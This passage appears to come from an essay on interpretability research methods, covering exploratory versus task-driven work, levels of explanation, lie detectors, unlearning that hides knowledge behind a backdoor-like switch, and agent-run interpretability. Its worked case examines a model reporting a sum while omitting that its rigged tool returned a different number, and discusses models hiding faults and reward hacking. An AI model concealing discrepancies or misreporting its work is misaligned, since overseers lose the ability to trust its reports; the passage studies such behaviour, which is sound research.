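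However, some useful ideas do not begin with a task. One commenter on the post argues that important discoveries mostly come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone chosen them for benefits expected within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks these can reduce the risks from AI should usually prefer them.

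The history of the Assistant Axis supports a compromise between open exploration and starting with a task. Lu and her colleagues began by asking what the Assistant is, and explored for a month or two without a precise goal. They asked whether holding a model near the Assistant's end of the axis would make it resist jailbreaks only after finding the axis. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that starting with a task might have led nowhere, but that without one the project might have remained a collection of interesting observations. They recommend setting a time limit on exploration and then looking for a test. They aim for two weeks, though they say the best length varies. Lindsey's team explores for longer, and Nanda and his colleagues think its early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue justify this.

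### When conditions change

A high-level description can work well for a long time and then fail without warning. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas in a bottle from

pV = nRT

where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. At high pressure the predictions become inaccurate, because the law ignores the space that molecules take up and the attraction between them. Nothing in the equation indicates where this will happen. Someone who knows about the molecules can work it out.

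The same could happen with a lie detector for language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a detector might recognise only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of the kind of admissions it learned from, so the score would not reveal that it misses models that deceive people without such admissions.

In unlearning, for example, developers test whether a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge by asking it questions on the subject, and conclude from a low score that it has. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that various unlearning methods had made worse at answering a set of questions about hacking. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, and found that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some worked much like a backdoor, in which a particular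 kind of input switches the model to different behaviour. A model that has forgotten the subject and one that withholds what it knows when the subject comes up would get the same test score, but only the second would be expected to answer correctly again if someone disabled the switch.

This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but it does not apply to every low-level description. An attribution graph covers one prompt and may be wrong about the next. The molecular account of a gas is useful at high pressure because it includes what the simple law leaves out. Current circuit diagrams omit part of the computation, so they may also omit what the high-level description leaves out. They help only if someone has tested them in the conditions where the high-level description might fail.

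### Working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more generally against starting from the parts. They see a large neural network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, with so many interacting parts that an explanation built up from them would be far too long for anyone to understand. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should begin with large-scale patterns in a network's representations and move to smaller parts only when necessary.

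The analogy is a good reason to expect useful descriptions at a high level, but it is less help in finding them. Meteorologists know that pressure and temperature are the right quantities, and physicists can explain why. Nobody has a similar list for language models, and researchers who start at a high level tend to begin with human concepts, which may not match how the model works.

For example, someone who assumed that a model adds numbers as people do would look for a carried 1. Mueller and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B, with little success. Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features and found that it adds by a very different method, which few people would have thought to look for. If Llama uses a similar method, work on small parts would have supplied the right high-level description.

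A network is also much easier to study than the weather. Researchers can run it again on the same input, change one number and see what happens. This makes working from the bottom up more practical than the analogy suggests, though it does not make the explanation any shorter.

### Could AI agents do the work?

Much of the pessimism about finding full mechanisms is about the amount of labour involved. By inneratom-ai's estimate, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. No team of people could read that many, but AI agents might be able to.

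Agents already do some of this work. Goodfire used them to describe neurons in its study of Qwen, and Shone and Dunlap let a Claude agent choose neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model through training. These results, along with Cammarata's estimate that most neurons are readable, have made a detailed account of mechanisms seem closer than it did in December 2025.

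One worry is that the agents may be weaker than the models they study. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt, 2026) argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn to represent the world in similar ways. If that is right, a small model will have something like most of the concepts in a large one. The small model would help least with concepts that only the large model has, and safety researchers may care most about those.

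Agents also do not remove the need for a higher level. Even if they correctly described all 286,000 neurons, a person who wanted to know why the model had lied would still need a summary, and that high-level description could be wrong. Automation makes descriptions easy to write, so more of the effort would have to go into checking them, because an agent's description of a neuron, like a person's, can sound right and still be false.

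### One misreported result at several levels

The choice of level is easier to assess for a particular question, such as why Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491, the correct sum, without mentioning that its rigged tool had returned 492. At least three explanations are possible:

- It had already worked out the answer and took no notice of the tool.
- It noticed the difference and trusted its own answer.
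- It noticed the difference and deliberately left it out.

The third would worry a developer most, because a model that hides a harmless discrepancy might also hide a serious one.

The easiest approach is to change the situation and run the model again. Researchers could have the tool return an error message. If the model still gave 491 as the tool's result, it was probably ignoring the tool's output. They could also use a sum too hard for the model to do unaided. If it then reported the tool's number accurately, having its own answer must be part of the cause of the original error. They could also tell the model that the user wants to hear about any faults in the tool. This should make it mention the difference if it had detected one, but it might also make it compare the numbers for the first time. A few dozen runs of each version would reveal large effects but leave some doubt about what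 happened in the original run.

Other levels could help to remove that doubt, at a higher cost.

| Level | What it could answer | Main cost | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which situations lead to a false report? | Dozens of runs for each change | Predict the result for a new sum and a new tool |
| Probe | Do the activations register that the numbers differ? | Labelled examples with and without a difference | Test it on other tools, then strengthen the signal and see whether the model mentions the difference |
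| Features and circuits | Where did 491 come from, and did 492 affect the answer? | Training a transcoder, and interpreting each graph by hand | Replace the model's early answer with one from another sum |
| Beliefs | Does the model take the tool to be faulty? | Tests of several kinds of behaviour | Change the supposed belief and see whether the model also stops rechecking the tool's later results |
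| Workspace | Are words such as "wrong" or "error" active? | Fitting a Jacobian lens once | Remove those words' vectors and compare with removing others |
| Persona | Does the assistant tend to hide faults? | Many different tasks | Predict whether it hides faults in tasks without tools |
| Plain-language description | What might be worth investigating? | Training a translator for the model | Confirm it with a different method |

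In its report on the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools.

For the misreported sum, the natural language autoencoder and the attribution graph both indicated that the model had worked out 491 early, which is consistent with all three explanations. To choose between them, researchers need to know whether the model noticed that the tool's result was different. The autoencoder's descriptions are weak evidence of this because, as Šekrst and Geld note, the translator reads one layer and leaves out whatever the model encodes at other depths. An attribution graph could show whether 492 contributed to the answer, but not why the model gave the tool's result so little weight, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

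A probe would be more useful here. Researchers could train it on cases where a tool's answer differs from the model's own and cases where the two agree. If the probe worked reliably on similar runs but found no sign of a difference in the original one, the first explanation would become more likely. If it did find one, strengthening the signal should make the model more likely to mention the problem. Once trained, a probe also takes little enough compute to use on a large scale. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an agent is earning a high score by cheating.

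Even then, a model that noticed the difference might have kept quiet because it thought the fault trivial. To find out whether it was hiding something, researchers would have to vary what it could gain by keeping quiet. They might tell it in some runs that the user will reject any answer from a faulty tool, and in others that the user will accept such an answer. If the model kept quiet mainly when admitting the fault would lose the user's approval, and did the same with missing files and failed software tests, researchers could predict more from a description of its character than from a circuit for one sum.

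How far researchers should go depends on what they intend to do with the answer. A developer who only wants accurate reports could stop after the first few prompt changes, add training examples in which tools return surprising results, and check the model on new tools. A developer deciding whether to let the model run unattended needs to know whether it conceals faults, which justifies the effort of using a probe and testing a wide range of tasks. A full account of how the model computed 491 would matter most to someone who wanted to change that computation, or who still had two explanations that no easier test had distinguished.
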